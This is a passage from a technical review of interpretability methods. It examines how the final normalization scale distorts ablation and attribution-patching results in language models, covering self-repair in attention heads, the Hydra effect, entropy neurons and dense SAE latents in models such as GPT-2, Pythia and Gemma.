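Another option is to compare the removed component with other components of the same model that change the scale by a similar amount. Gong and colleagues used this kind of matching with other criteria. They wanted to know whether removing three attention heads exposes backup heads because of what the removed heads do, or merely because it disturbs the model. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. On new prompts, removing the matched sets gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, while removing the original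 heads gave about 0.94. An experimenter could add the scale ratio to the matching criteria.

Edits of the same size can have different effects on the scale. Vardhan and Teja compared lengthening or shortening a residual with rotating it, and moved the vector by the same distance in both cases to separate length from direction. For a residual of length 20 and a distance of 5, lengthening or shortening changes the length by 25%, while rotation doesn't change it at all. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 would change it by 3%. A random vector of the same size as the edit under study therefore doesn't control for the edit's effect on the scale.

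### Comparing models of different sizes

A direction can contribute equally to the logits in two models and still give different ablation results, because its alignment with the residual stream differs. Suppose it contributes 1 logit in both, but its alignment is 0.3 in the small model and 0.6 in the large one. Removing it and recomputing the scale amplifies the remaining logits by 5% in the small model and 25% in the large one. If a paper reports only the recomputed-scale effect, this difference could be mistaken for a change in what the direction does. Random directions don't provide a fixed baseline either, since their typical alignment falls from 0.036 at 768 dimensions to 0.014 at 5,120.

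Researchers should therefore report the alignment and the scale ratio separately for each model, preferably with their spread over tokens. An average alignment can be misleading because the ratio rises steeply as the alignment approaches 1. If the alignment is 0 on half the tokens and 0.9 on the other half, the average alignment of 0.45 corresponds to a ratio of 1.12, but the average ratio is 1.65.

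The effect of freezing can reverse between models, as it did between the two model sizes in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Vardhan and Teja found that rotating the residual by a distance of 2 increased the loss 23 times as much as changing its length in Pythia-410M, and 57 times as much in Pythia-1.4B. They suggest that direction may become more important with model size, but a distance of 2 may be a different fraction of the residual's length in each model. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length instead did about five times as much damage as rotations. All of these edits were in the middle of the network, so they don't show how much the final normalization varies between models.

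### Gradient estimates with a frozen denominator

Running a separate patching experiment for every neuron or head of a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. In the backward pass through the normalization, letting the denominator S vary with x gives the ordinary derivative, (1/S)·(I − x·xᵀ/‖x‖²), while holding S fixed gives the frozen derivative, (1/S)·I.

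For an edit to the final residual, the frozen derivative gives the frozen-scale change in the logits exactly, because nothing between the residual and the logits is nonlinear once the scale is frozen. The ordinary derivative only approximates the recomputed-scale effect, and the approximation can be poor for large edits. For the direction that gives "red" 1 logit, the ordinary derivative predicts a change in the centred logit of −0.67 + 0.36 × 2.00 = +0.05. The actual change with the scale recomputed is −0.33, so the prediction has the wrong sign. The frozen derivative predicts −0.67, which has the right sign but is twice the recomputed-scale effect.

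Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, analyse when freezing the scale improves the estimate. Their toy model only divides a vector by its length. If the original vector is (1, 0) and the patched vector is (a, b), the true output is (a, b) divided by its length. The ordinary gradient estimate omits movement along the original vector and gives (1, b), while the frozen estimate gives (a, b). The error is the distance between the estimate and the true output.

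| Patched vector | True output | Error, ordinary gradient | Error, frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1): same length, at a right angle | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.9, 0): same direction, 10% shorter | (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| (0.64, 0.48): after projection with k = 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Freezing the scale is exact if the patched vector has the same length as the original. Kramár and colleagues show that it also helps whenever the angle between the two exceeds 60 degrees, leaving aside unusual cases where a is above 1. It mostly hurts when the vectors are close together, because the frozen error equals the change in length, whereas the ordinary error shrinks with the square of the patch's size. Halving the patch therefore roughly halves the frozen error but cuts the ordinary error to a quarter.

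Projection ablation is an exception because it shortens the vector by only about k²/2 for small k. By the same formulas, the ordinary error is always √(1 + k²) times the frozen one, so freezing is slightly better for every projection in the toy model. The ordinary error is 2% larger at k = 0.2 and 17% larger at k = 0.6.

Kramár and colleagues expect freezing the scale to be generally unhelpful when patching single neurons and heads, because these change the residual stream only a little. They expect it to help when patching the whole residual stream, where the original and patched-in vectors often have similar lengths but point in different directions. They did not test this on language models. Baroni and colleagues later patched the whole residual stream in a version of GPT-2 Small without normalization and found that attribution patching was no more accurate.

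Edin and colleagues tested a frozen denominator on language models, but for a different purpose. They want to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components at once, and they regard the rescaling after a single removal as a distortion that makes each component look less important. Their method saves the denominator of every normalization during the forward pass, then divides the gradient by it in the backward pass instead of differentiating through the normalization. It also changes how gradients pass through softmax in the attention layers and through multiplications.

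To measure what each change contributes, they ranked the words of a prompt by importance and then removed the top-ranked words cumulatively. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on six datasets. Without the frozen denominators, the score on this test fell in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, it fell from 0.69 to 0.36 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. In Qwen-2.5 3B, it did not fall on any dataset, and it rose from 0.63 to 0.81 on hate-speech detection. A companion test removes the lowest-ranked words, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the ranking is good. Without the frozen denominators, the result on this second test was worse in 29 of the 30 combinations.

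Freezing the denominators without the other two changes was much less reliable. It improved the score for removing top-ranked words in only 16 of the 30 combinations, and it lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.18 on hate-speech detection in Qwen-2.5 3B. The benefit therefore depends on the rest of the method. Edin and colleagues froze every normalization in the network, so their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from freezing the final one.

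## Attention heads whose removal the scale partly hides

Removing an attention head often lowers the logit of the correct next token by less than the head contributed to it. Researchers call this shortfall self-repair, because the rest of the model seems to compensate for the loss. Rushing and Nanda showed that part of the shortfall comes from the final normalization, which rescales what remains after the head is removed.

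### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, had reported a similar shortfall for whole layers. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the centred logit of the model's top token with the drop in that logit after they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the contribution, since removing a layer should also harm later layers that use its output. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

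The team attributed the gap to changes in later layers. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

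Rescaling could also have contributed to the gap, because the team held the RMSNorm divisor fixed when measuring contributions, but the ablated model recalculated it. It is less clear whether rescaling affects the 70% figure, because the team does not specify which divisor they used to measure contributions in the ablated run. The figure excludes rescaling if they used the original divisor, but includes some if they used the recalculated one.

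However, rescaling can't explain the pattern in their examples. A smaller divisor would amplify every layer's contribution by the same factor, but one attention layer's contribution grew while the others barely changed. It would also have made the negative feed-forward contributions more negative, but they shrank towards zero.

### Measuring self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They ran the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained, and other models on fewer tokens. For each token they recorded the head's direct effect, by which they mean its direct logit attribution: its contribution to the centred logit of the correct next token at the original scale. They then replaced the head's output with its output on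 unrelated text and recorded how the logit changed. Their definition is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement contributes nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, self-repair is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, meaning that later components worked worse without the head.

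Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect for each head. This probably makes the scale look more important than it is on typical text, because a head that strongly predicts the correct token tends to be more closely aligned with the residual stream.

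Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the logit changes after its removal. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct logit.

### Heads with nothing after them

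After a typical head is removed, later heads, later feed-forward layers and the final normalization can all change the effect on the output. For a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, only the final normalization can do so, because Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part reads the residual stream after that layer's heads have written to it, so it can also change the effect of removing a last-layer head.

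For such a head, the two-term formula for a change of logit reduces to

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(z + Δ)

where z is the original logit and Δ is the change in the head's direct effect. Their sum is the logit that would remain if the scale stayed the same. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, a scale ratio of 1.02 adds back 0.19, or 38% of the contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for the head L11H2 (layer 11, head 2, counting from zero) on its top 2% of tokens. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation, which replaces the head's whole output with zeros. In most cases, the scale changed by only a few percent. Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it demonstrates the effect well, so these percentages are not estimates for a typical head.

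On some tokens, zeroing the output of another last-layer head raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda label this head L11H10 in the text and L11H0 in the figure. They found that zeroing it can shorten the residual by around 5%, which is enough to raise a positive logit if the head supplies less than 5% of that logit.

Zero ablation does not always change the scale more than the alternatives. In GPT-2 Small, it had the largest effect for the last-layer head L11H3, but all three kinds of ablation produced similar ratios for another head in the same layer. GPT-2 is a less clean test because its last feed-forward layer can also respond to the ablation.

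### How the 30% estimate was made

For heads in earlier layers, Rushing and Nanda had to separate the scale from the other responses. They split self-repair into three parts:

self-repair = changes in later heads + changes in later feed-forward layers + remainder

They measured the first two parts as changes in direct effect at the original scale and assigned the remainder to the final normalization. With r for the scale ratio and the sum running over the ablated head and everything after it, the remainder is

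(r − 1)·(z + ΣΔ)

This is the final normalization's rescaling of the logit that remains after the other changes. It excludes the normalizations inside the network. If one of those amplifies the input to a later head, the resulting change counts as that head's response.

The calculation covered GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, again with resample ablation on each head's top 2% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda expressed the remainder on each token as a percentage of the head's direct effect on that token. They clipped these percentages to between 0 and 100, then averaged them. In most of the models, many layers averaged around 30%.

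The clipping was meant to limit extreme values. When a direct effect is close to zero, even a tiny remainder is thousands of percent of it, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. But clipping biases the result upwards when the true percentage is small or varies in sign. Suppose the scale offsets 60% of the direct effect on half of the tokens and adds 60% to the loss on the other half. The true average is zero, but clipping the negative values to zero raises it to 30%.

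An average of 30% could mean that the scale offsets 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the second reading may be partly right, since the remainder is often larger than the direct effect. They recommend treating the estimate "more as a directional metric" that shows the effect exists. Other measurements support the direction of the estimate. The scale shrank on nearly all the selected tokens for L11H2, and the average remainders in logits, which need no clipping, were also significant in later layers.

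### Thirty percent of what?

Rushing and Nanda describe the 30% as two different quantities. In the appendix that explains the calculation, it is the share of a head's direct effect that the normalization restores. In the introduction and discussion, it is the share of self-repair that the normalization explains. Suppose a head contributes 1 logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.4, so that self-repair is 0.6. The normalization would then account for 0.3 logits, or half of the self-repair, under the first description and 0.18 logits under the second.

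The calculation divides by the direct effect, so its result is a share of the direct effect rather than of self-repair. The two shares would be equal only if self-repair restored the entire direct effect, and the same experiments show that it usually doesn't. When repair is incomplete, normalization that restores 30% of the direct effect accounts for more than 30% of the repair. For last-layer heads in Pythia, normalization accounts for all of the repair, however small. The discussion's statement that normalization explains "up to around 30%" of self-repair may therefore understate its role.

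Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, and they expected nearly all of the repair to come from attention heads and feed-forward layers. But rescaling would happen even if every other component produced exactly the same output as before. Whatever share of the repair it explains, a gap between a component's contribution and the effect of removing it, like the gap that led researchers to propose the Hydra effect, is therefore not enough to show that later layers compensate.

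The softmax inside attention layers can similarly hide the effect of an ablation. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head that attends equally to two positions carrying the same information. If an experimenter suppresses the attention score of one position, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Replacing the head's whole output bypasses the softmax but still changes the final scale.

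### Neurons that stop cancelling a signal

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from changes in later components. Rushing and Nanda illustrate one mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, with a component that adds x to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If removing the first component also stops the second from responding, the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair because the later component no longer subtracts it, even though no component has taken over the first one's role.

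Rushing and Nanda examined the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M after ablating L10H11, a head in the previous layer. On the 2% of tokens where the feed-forward layer repaired the most, the neuron that contributed most to the repair typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. A change in the final scale cannot produce this result, because they measured both values at the original scale.

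A few neurons often account for much of the repair. On more than 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. The neurons that offset the most differ from text to text, though. For head L10H11, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

It is hard to say how much of the total these neurons explain. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change after an ablation, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel. The largest positive changes can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda mention that a few neurons often accounted for the vast majority of a layer's repair, but give no summary figure.

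Layers also often partly cancel each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer adjust its correction. Removing a layer from such a model should therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. This can't fully explain self-repair, because the team found no such pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda found self-repair.

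### Later tests on newer models

No study seems to have repeated the 30% estimate on newer models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran the closest test in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually changed these neurons' activations from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

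Of 81 later neurons and attention directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of the 68 had been opposing the core neurons' signal and opposed it less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because this existing opposition weakens. They also dispute Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. They argue that setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, so the response looks erratic even if the underlying relation is simple. Their account may explain some of the noise, but it can't explain self-repair for last-layer heads in Pythia, which have no later components to oppose them.

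Ahmad and colleagues checked the final scale in three of the models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 50 pairs of statements for each. After a full swap of the core activations, the average scale ratio ranged from 0.99 to 1.08. They calculated that rescaling could account for at most 0.6% of the change in one important later neuron per model after a full swap, and at most 4.5% when they pushed the activations several times further. In many cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. Some neurons went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because the scale ratio is positive. On true statements, for example, the Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +0.47 logits.

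These small percentages are compatible with the 30% estimate because Rushing and Nanda measured how rescaling affects the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how it affects one neuron's contribution. The effect on the whole output can be much larger. In Gemma, after a full swap on false statements, the average scale ratio was 1.08 and "false" led "true" by 2.80 logits. At the original scale, the lead would have been about 2.6 logits (ignoring Gemma's cap on large logits). Rescaling therefore added about 0.2 logits, a third of the 0.61 that the important neuron contributed.

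The interventions also differ. Swapping an activation puts a signal of similar or greater size in its place, so it does not necessarily shorten the residual. Ahmad and colleagues expect deletion to shorten the residual, and say the scale then has a real effect that "must be controlled".

Only Gong and colleagues deleted heads while holding the scale fixed. They used the older GPT-2 Small and fixed the scale of every normalization. The backup heads' importance still grew 81% as much as it did when the scale could change.

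### What to do in an ablation experiment

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the residual's length the most. They also mention the option of path patching, which sends a component's changed output only along chosen routes through the model.

Avoiding zero ablation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Resample ablation also shrank the scale on most of the tokens selected for L11H2. Freezing the final scale completely removes the part of the self-repair caused by the change in scale.

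The correction matters less when the aim is only to find which components belong to a circuit, the small part of a model responsible for a particular task. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually far more important than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones stand out. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, especially if rescaling hides different shares of their effects. Suppose one head contributes 1 logit and another 0.8, and rescaling hides 40% of the first contribution and 10% of the second. The measured effects are 0.6 and 0.72, so an experimenter who keeps only heads above 0.7 would discard the head that contributes more.

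## Neurons that act almost entirely through the scale

In experiments on attention heads, the change in the normalization scale is usually a side effect that the experimenter wants to remove. But a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer do little except change that scale, so freezing it removes the effect that an experiment on them should measure.

### Large weights, almost no effect on the logits

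Gurnee and colleagues found such a neuron while searching for neurons with unusually large weights. They studied replications of GPT-2 trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. A neuron should therefore keep large weights only if they improve the model's predictions, so the researchers expected these neurons to be important. Most were uninteresting and mainly activated on the marker at the start of a text. L23.945 (layer 23, neuron 945) in one copy of GPT-2 Medium was an exception. It had the 15th largest weight norm in the model, but the lowest variance of logit effects of any neuron.

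A neuron adds its output weights w, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The unembedding turns w into one logit change per token. If these changes are all about equal, softmax cancels them, so their variance over the vocabulary is a better guide to the neuron's influence than their average size. Stolfo and colleagues use a version that does not depend on the length of w:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of cos(w, uₜ)

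where uₜ is the row of the unembedding that produces the logit of token t. When they plotted the length of w against LogitVar for the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small, a small group stood out with long output weights and very low variance.

L23.945 is in the last layer, so only the final normalization and the unembedding act on its output. Gurnee and colleagues, who called it an entropy neuron, hypothesized that it lengthens the residual, which raises the scale and squeezes all the logits together, much like a higher sampling temperature. To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at various values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with very large weights or very low logit variance. Larger activations of L23.945 dramatically raised the scale and increased entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token.

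They also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886). Raising its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. A copy of GPT-2 Small contained a more extreme pair.

Opposite effects like these are possible because a neuron's effect on the residual's length depends on what other components have written along the same direction. Suppose a neuron's output weights have length 5 and lie along a direction d that the unembedding maps to zero. The part of the residual perpendicular to d has length 20. When the residual has no component along d, the logits of "red", "green" and "blue" are 4, 2 and 0, as in the earlier worked example.

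| Activation | Residual length, nothing else along d | Entropy (nats) | Residual length, other components add −10 along d | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.44 | 22.4 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 0.46 | 20.6 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 0.51 | 20.0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 0.66 | 22.4 | 0.51 |

If nothing else lies along d, every increase in activation raises entropy. The first unit of activation adds only 0.02 nats because the length depends on the square of the coefficient, so the neuron needs large weights or activations to have much effect. If other components have already written −10 along d, the neuron cancels their contribution as its activation rises to 2, so entropy falls up to that point and rises afterwards.

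Gurnee and colleagues found cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, and suggested that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Cancellation along d could explain some of these cases, though they did not test this. They also warned that setting a neuron's activation to chosen values doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty on ordinary text.

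### Ablation with and without the scale

Stolfo and colleagues therefore studied the activations that occur naturally. They chose six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and compared them with 100 random neurons from the model. For each neuron, they replaced the activation n with its average n̄, which changes the final residual to

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)·w

With ℓ for the loss on the token that actually comes next, the total effect (recomputed scale) and the direct effect (frozen scale) are

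total effect: TE = average of | ℓ(W·x/S + b) − ℓ(W·x′/S′ + b) |

direct effect: DE = average of | ℓ(W·x/S + b) − ℓ(W·x′/S + b) |

For the neuron in the table, the effect of mean ablation on the loss depends on whether the scale is recomputed or frozen. Suppose that nothing else lies along d, the neuron's average activation is 1, and its activation on the current token is 4. Mean ablation then shortens the residual from 28.3 to 20.6. With the scale recomputed, the loss falls by 0.11 nats if the next token is "red" and rises by 0.41 nats if it is "green". With the scale frozen, the loss does not change in either case.

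The text was 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. The total effect (TE) and direct effect (DE) differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total, so the share of the effect that depends on the scale, 1 − DE/TE, was close to 1.

### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

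An entropy neuron with long output weights can leave the logits nearly unchanged only if those weights lie along directions to which the unembedding barely responds. Stolfo and colleagues looked for such directions with a singular value decomposition, which factors the unembedding as

W = U·Σ·Vᵀ

In GPT-2 Small, the columns of V are 768 perpendicular unit directions in the residual stream, and the diagonal of Σ holds a singular value σⱼ for each direction vⱼ. Moving the normalized residual one unit along vⱼ changes the logits by a vector of length σⱼ, so moving it along a direction with a singular value of zero would not change the logits.

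The singular values of the unembedding matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755. Training has left the last dozen or so directions with almost no direct influence on the logits, and Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space. They found this striking because the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, which leaves ample room for every direction to affect the logits differently.

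For each neuron, they computed the fraction ρ of its output weights' length that lies in this space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ·w‖ / ‖w‖

where V₀ contains the last 12 directions. A random vector in 768 dimensions would have a ρ of about 0.125, since 12 is 1/64 of 768. The six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively within the null space. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest shares of their effect mediated by the scale. This agreement is good evidence for the mechanism because ρ comes from the weights alone, whereas the mediated share comes from ablations on text.

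Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, may help create the null space. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it encourages a model to store information redundantly, which makes rows of the unembedding depend on one another. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower with dropout, especially the ten or so smallest. This comparison covers one small model and concerns the null space, so it does not show that dropout produces entropy neurons.

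### Why standard methods miss these neurons

Direct logit attribution calculates a neuron's contribution to the logits as n·W·w/S. For a neuron that writes into the effective null space, W·w is close to zero, so this calculated contribution is small for every logit even when the neuron's activation is large.

A frozen-scale ablation only subtracts this contribution, so it also misses the neuron's effect through the scale. Because both methods hold S constant, agreement between them doesn't confirm that the neuron is unimportant. Testing a sample of ordinary neurons wouldn't reveal the problem either, since freezing the scale made little difference for the random neurons in GPT-2 Small.

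Recomputing the scale is necessary but may not be enough, because some outcome measures barely respond to rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in LLaMA2 7B on 4,000 tokens. Ablating those that work through the normalization changed the entropy of the output but rarely the predicted token, so an experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed their effect. Average loss can also understate it. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three such neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in GPT-2 Medium, entropy was affected disproportionately more than loss. In models fine-tuned to run without normalization, these neurons have no variable scale to act through.

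To detect an entropy neuron, an experimenter therefore needs to recompute the scale and measure entropy or the loss on individual tokens.

### Less confidence on repeated text

Lowering a model's confidence reduces the loss on confident mistakes and increases it on correct predictions. Stolfo and colleagues examined this trade-off for neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest entropy neurons, by clipping its activation so that it never exceeded its average. Without clipping, the neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but it prevented much larger losses on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss from this mistake. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, had similar effects.

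Stolfo and colleagues call this a hedging mechanism, and later work such as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has adopted the description. However, any softening of the distribution would raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others. Showing that the hedging is useful overall would also require evidence that the neuron activates more when the model is likely to be overconfident.

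Models are likely to be overconfident on repeated text. When a phrase appears a second time, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. The model can then become very confident, although the text may continue differently. For example, after "Mr. Smith" and a second "Mr.", another surname could follow.

To study this case, the team built 200-token sequences by repeating 100 tokens of C4 text. Loss and entropy both fell sharply during the second copy. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their average activation substantially, and entropy neurons changed more than other neurons in the last layer. The team then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy to its average from the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 70%.

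The 70% reduction in entropy may be small in absolute terms, because the model was already confident during the second copy. It was also measured with the scale recomputed, so it includes any direct effect on the logits. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the largest reduction was about 20%.

Not all of the neurons raised entropy. Clipping neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly increased it, so their higher activations had been making the model more confident. The cancellation in the table above could produce this result if other components wrote in the opposite direction.

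The team also tested whether induction heads control the neurons. They forced the strongest induction head, L5H1, to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches it off. The average activation of neuron 11.2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Doing the same to other heads in the same layers had little effect.

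A further experiment replaced L5H1's output with its average output during repetition. This removes information about which token to copy but keeps any general signal that text is repeating. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of L5H1's influence on it seems to come from a general signal. The signal probably passes through later components, since the induction heads' direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons was often in the wrong direction to explain the change.

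*INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers from retrieved documents, reports similar results for question answering. Most entropy neurons in the models it covers were more active when induction heads were more active. Mean-ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy on CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little.

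### How much goes through the scale in other models

Stolfo and colleagues also looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. For these models, they defined the null space as the weakest 1% of the unembedding's directions, or about 40 directions in LLaMA2 7B. In every model, some last-layer neurons wrote mostly into this space.

The scale's share of the entropy neurons' effect varied a lot between models, though. It was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Freezing the scale would therefore leave about a fifth of the average change in loss in the first group and 60–70% in the second. In Pythia and Gemma, even the neurons that best match the pattern do not act almost entirely through the scale.

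Stolfo and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in architecture and training, but did not investigate which of these matter. They also note that other mechanisms probably regulate confidence, and they identified one, a set of neurons that move the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Researchers can also divide the residual stream into units other than neurons, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's internal vector as a sum of directions, with only a few latents active at a time. Some latents are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense latents were artifacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many of them reflect real computations, including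 the control of entropy through the scale.

They used an existing SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the residual stream at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. A latent's encoder weights determine when it activates. For each latent, they computed what fraction of these weights' length lies in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding. This fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents. Of the few above 0.2, 75% were dense, meaning active on more than 10% of tokens. These dense latents made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE.

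The threshold of 0.2 is much weaker than what is seen in GPT-2 Small, where entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space. A vector with 0.2 of its length in the ten directions has only 4% of its squared length there. The fraction also measures what a latent reads from the residual stream, while what it writes depends on its decoder direction. So the geometry alone isn't enough to conclude that these latents act through the scale.

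Sun and colleagues tested these latents' effect on the output by replacing the residual's value along a latent's decoder direction with a constant taken from the SAE's bias. They did this on 10,000 tokens of C4 for latents with a fraction above 0.3, and for 50 random latents as a control. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the team tested only one from each pair.

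Some of the selected latents changed entropy much more than the random ones. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and ablating its direction lowered entropy. Freezing the RMSNorm scale during the ablation substantially reduced the change in entropy. The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlated strongly with the model's output entropy.

Comparing the two runs gives much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the direction could track uncertainty without influencing it. The random latents show that the effect is unusual, but they are not matched for their effect on the scale, so the frozen-scale run is still needed to show that the effect passes through the scale. The result applies mainly to one pair of latents. Several others that met the geometric criterion had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest these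 may track other internal signals.

### When ablation changes the answer

Entropy neurons should mostly affect a model's confidence without changing its top prediction. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether these neurons still influence which answer a model gives when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, then asks the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, give the answer it learned in training, "France", or say something else.

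They selected last-layer neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ in five models. They dropped the requirement of large weights because the neurons that met both criteria in Llama-3-8B had relatively small weights. They then set these neurons to their average activations and compared the answers with those from doing the same to 100 equally large random sets of neurons. The table gives the share of answers that changed type, with the average for the random sets in parentheses where available.

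| Model | All answers that changed type | From "something else" to the context | From the stored answer to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The overall change from ablating them was larger than for 98–99% of random neuron sets in GPT-2 Small, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and larger than for 91–93% in the other two models. But at most 1% of answers changed. In four models, the shift towards the context came mainly from answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. Answers switched from stored knowledge to the context more often than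 under random ablation in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B, so the evidence that these neurons favour stored knowledge over the context is weak.

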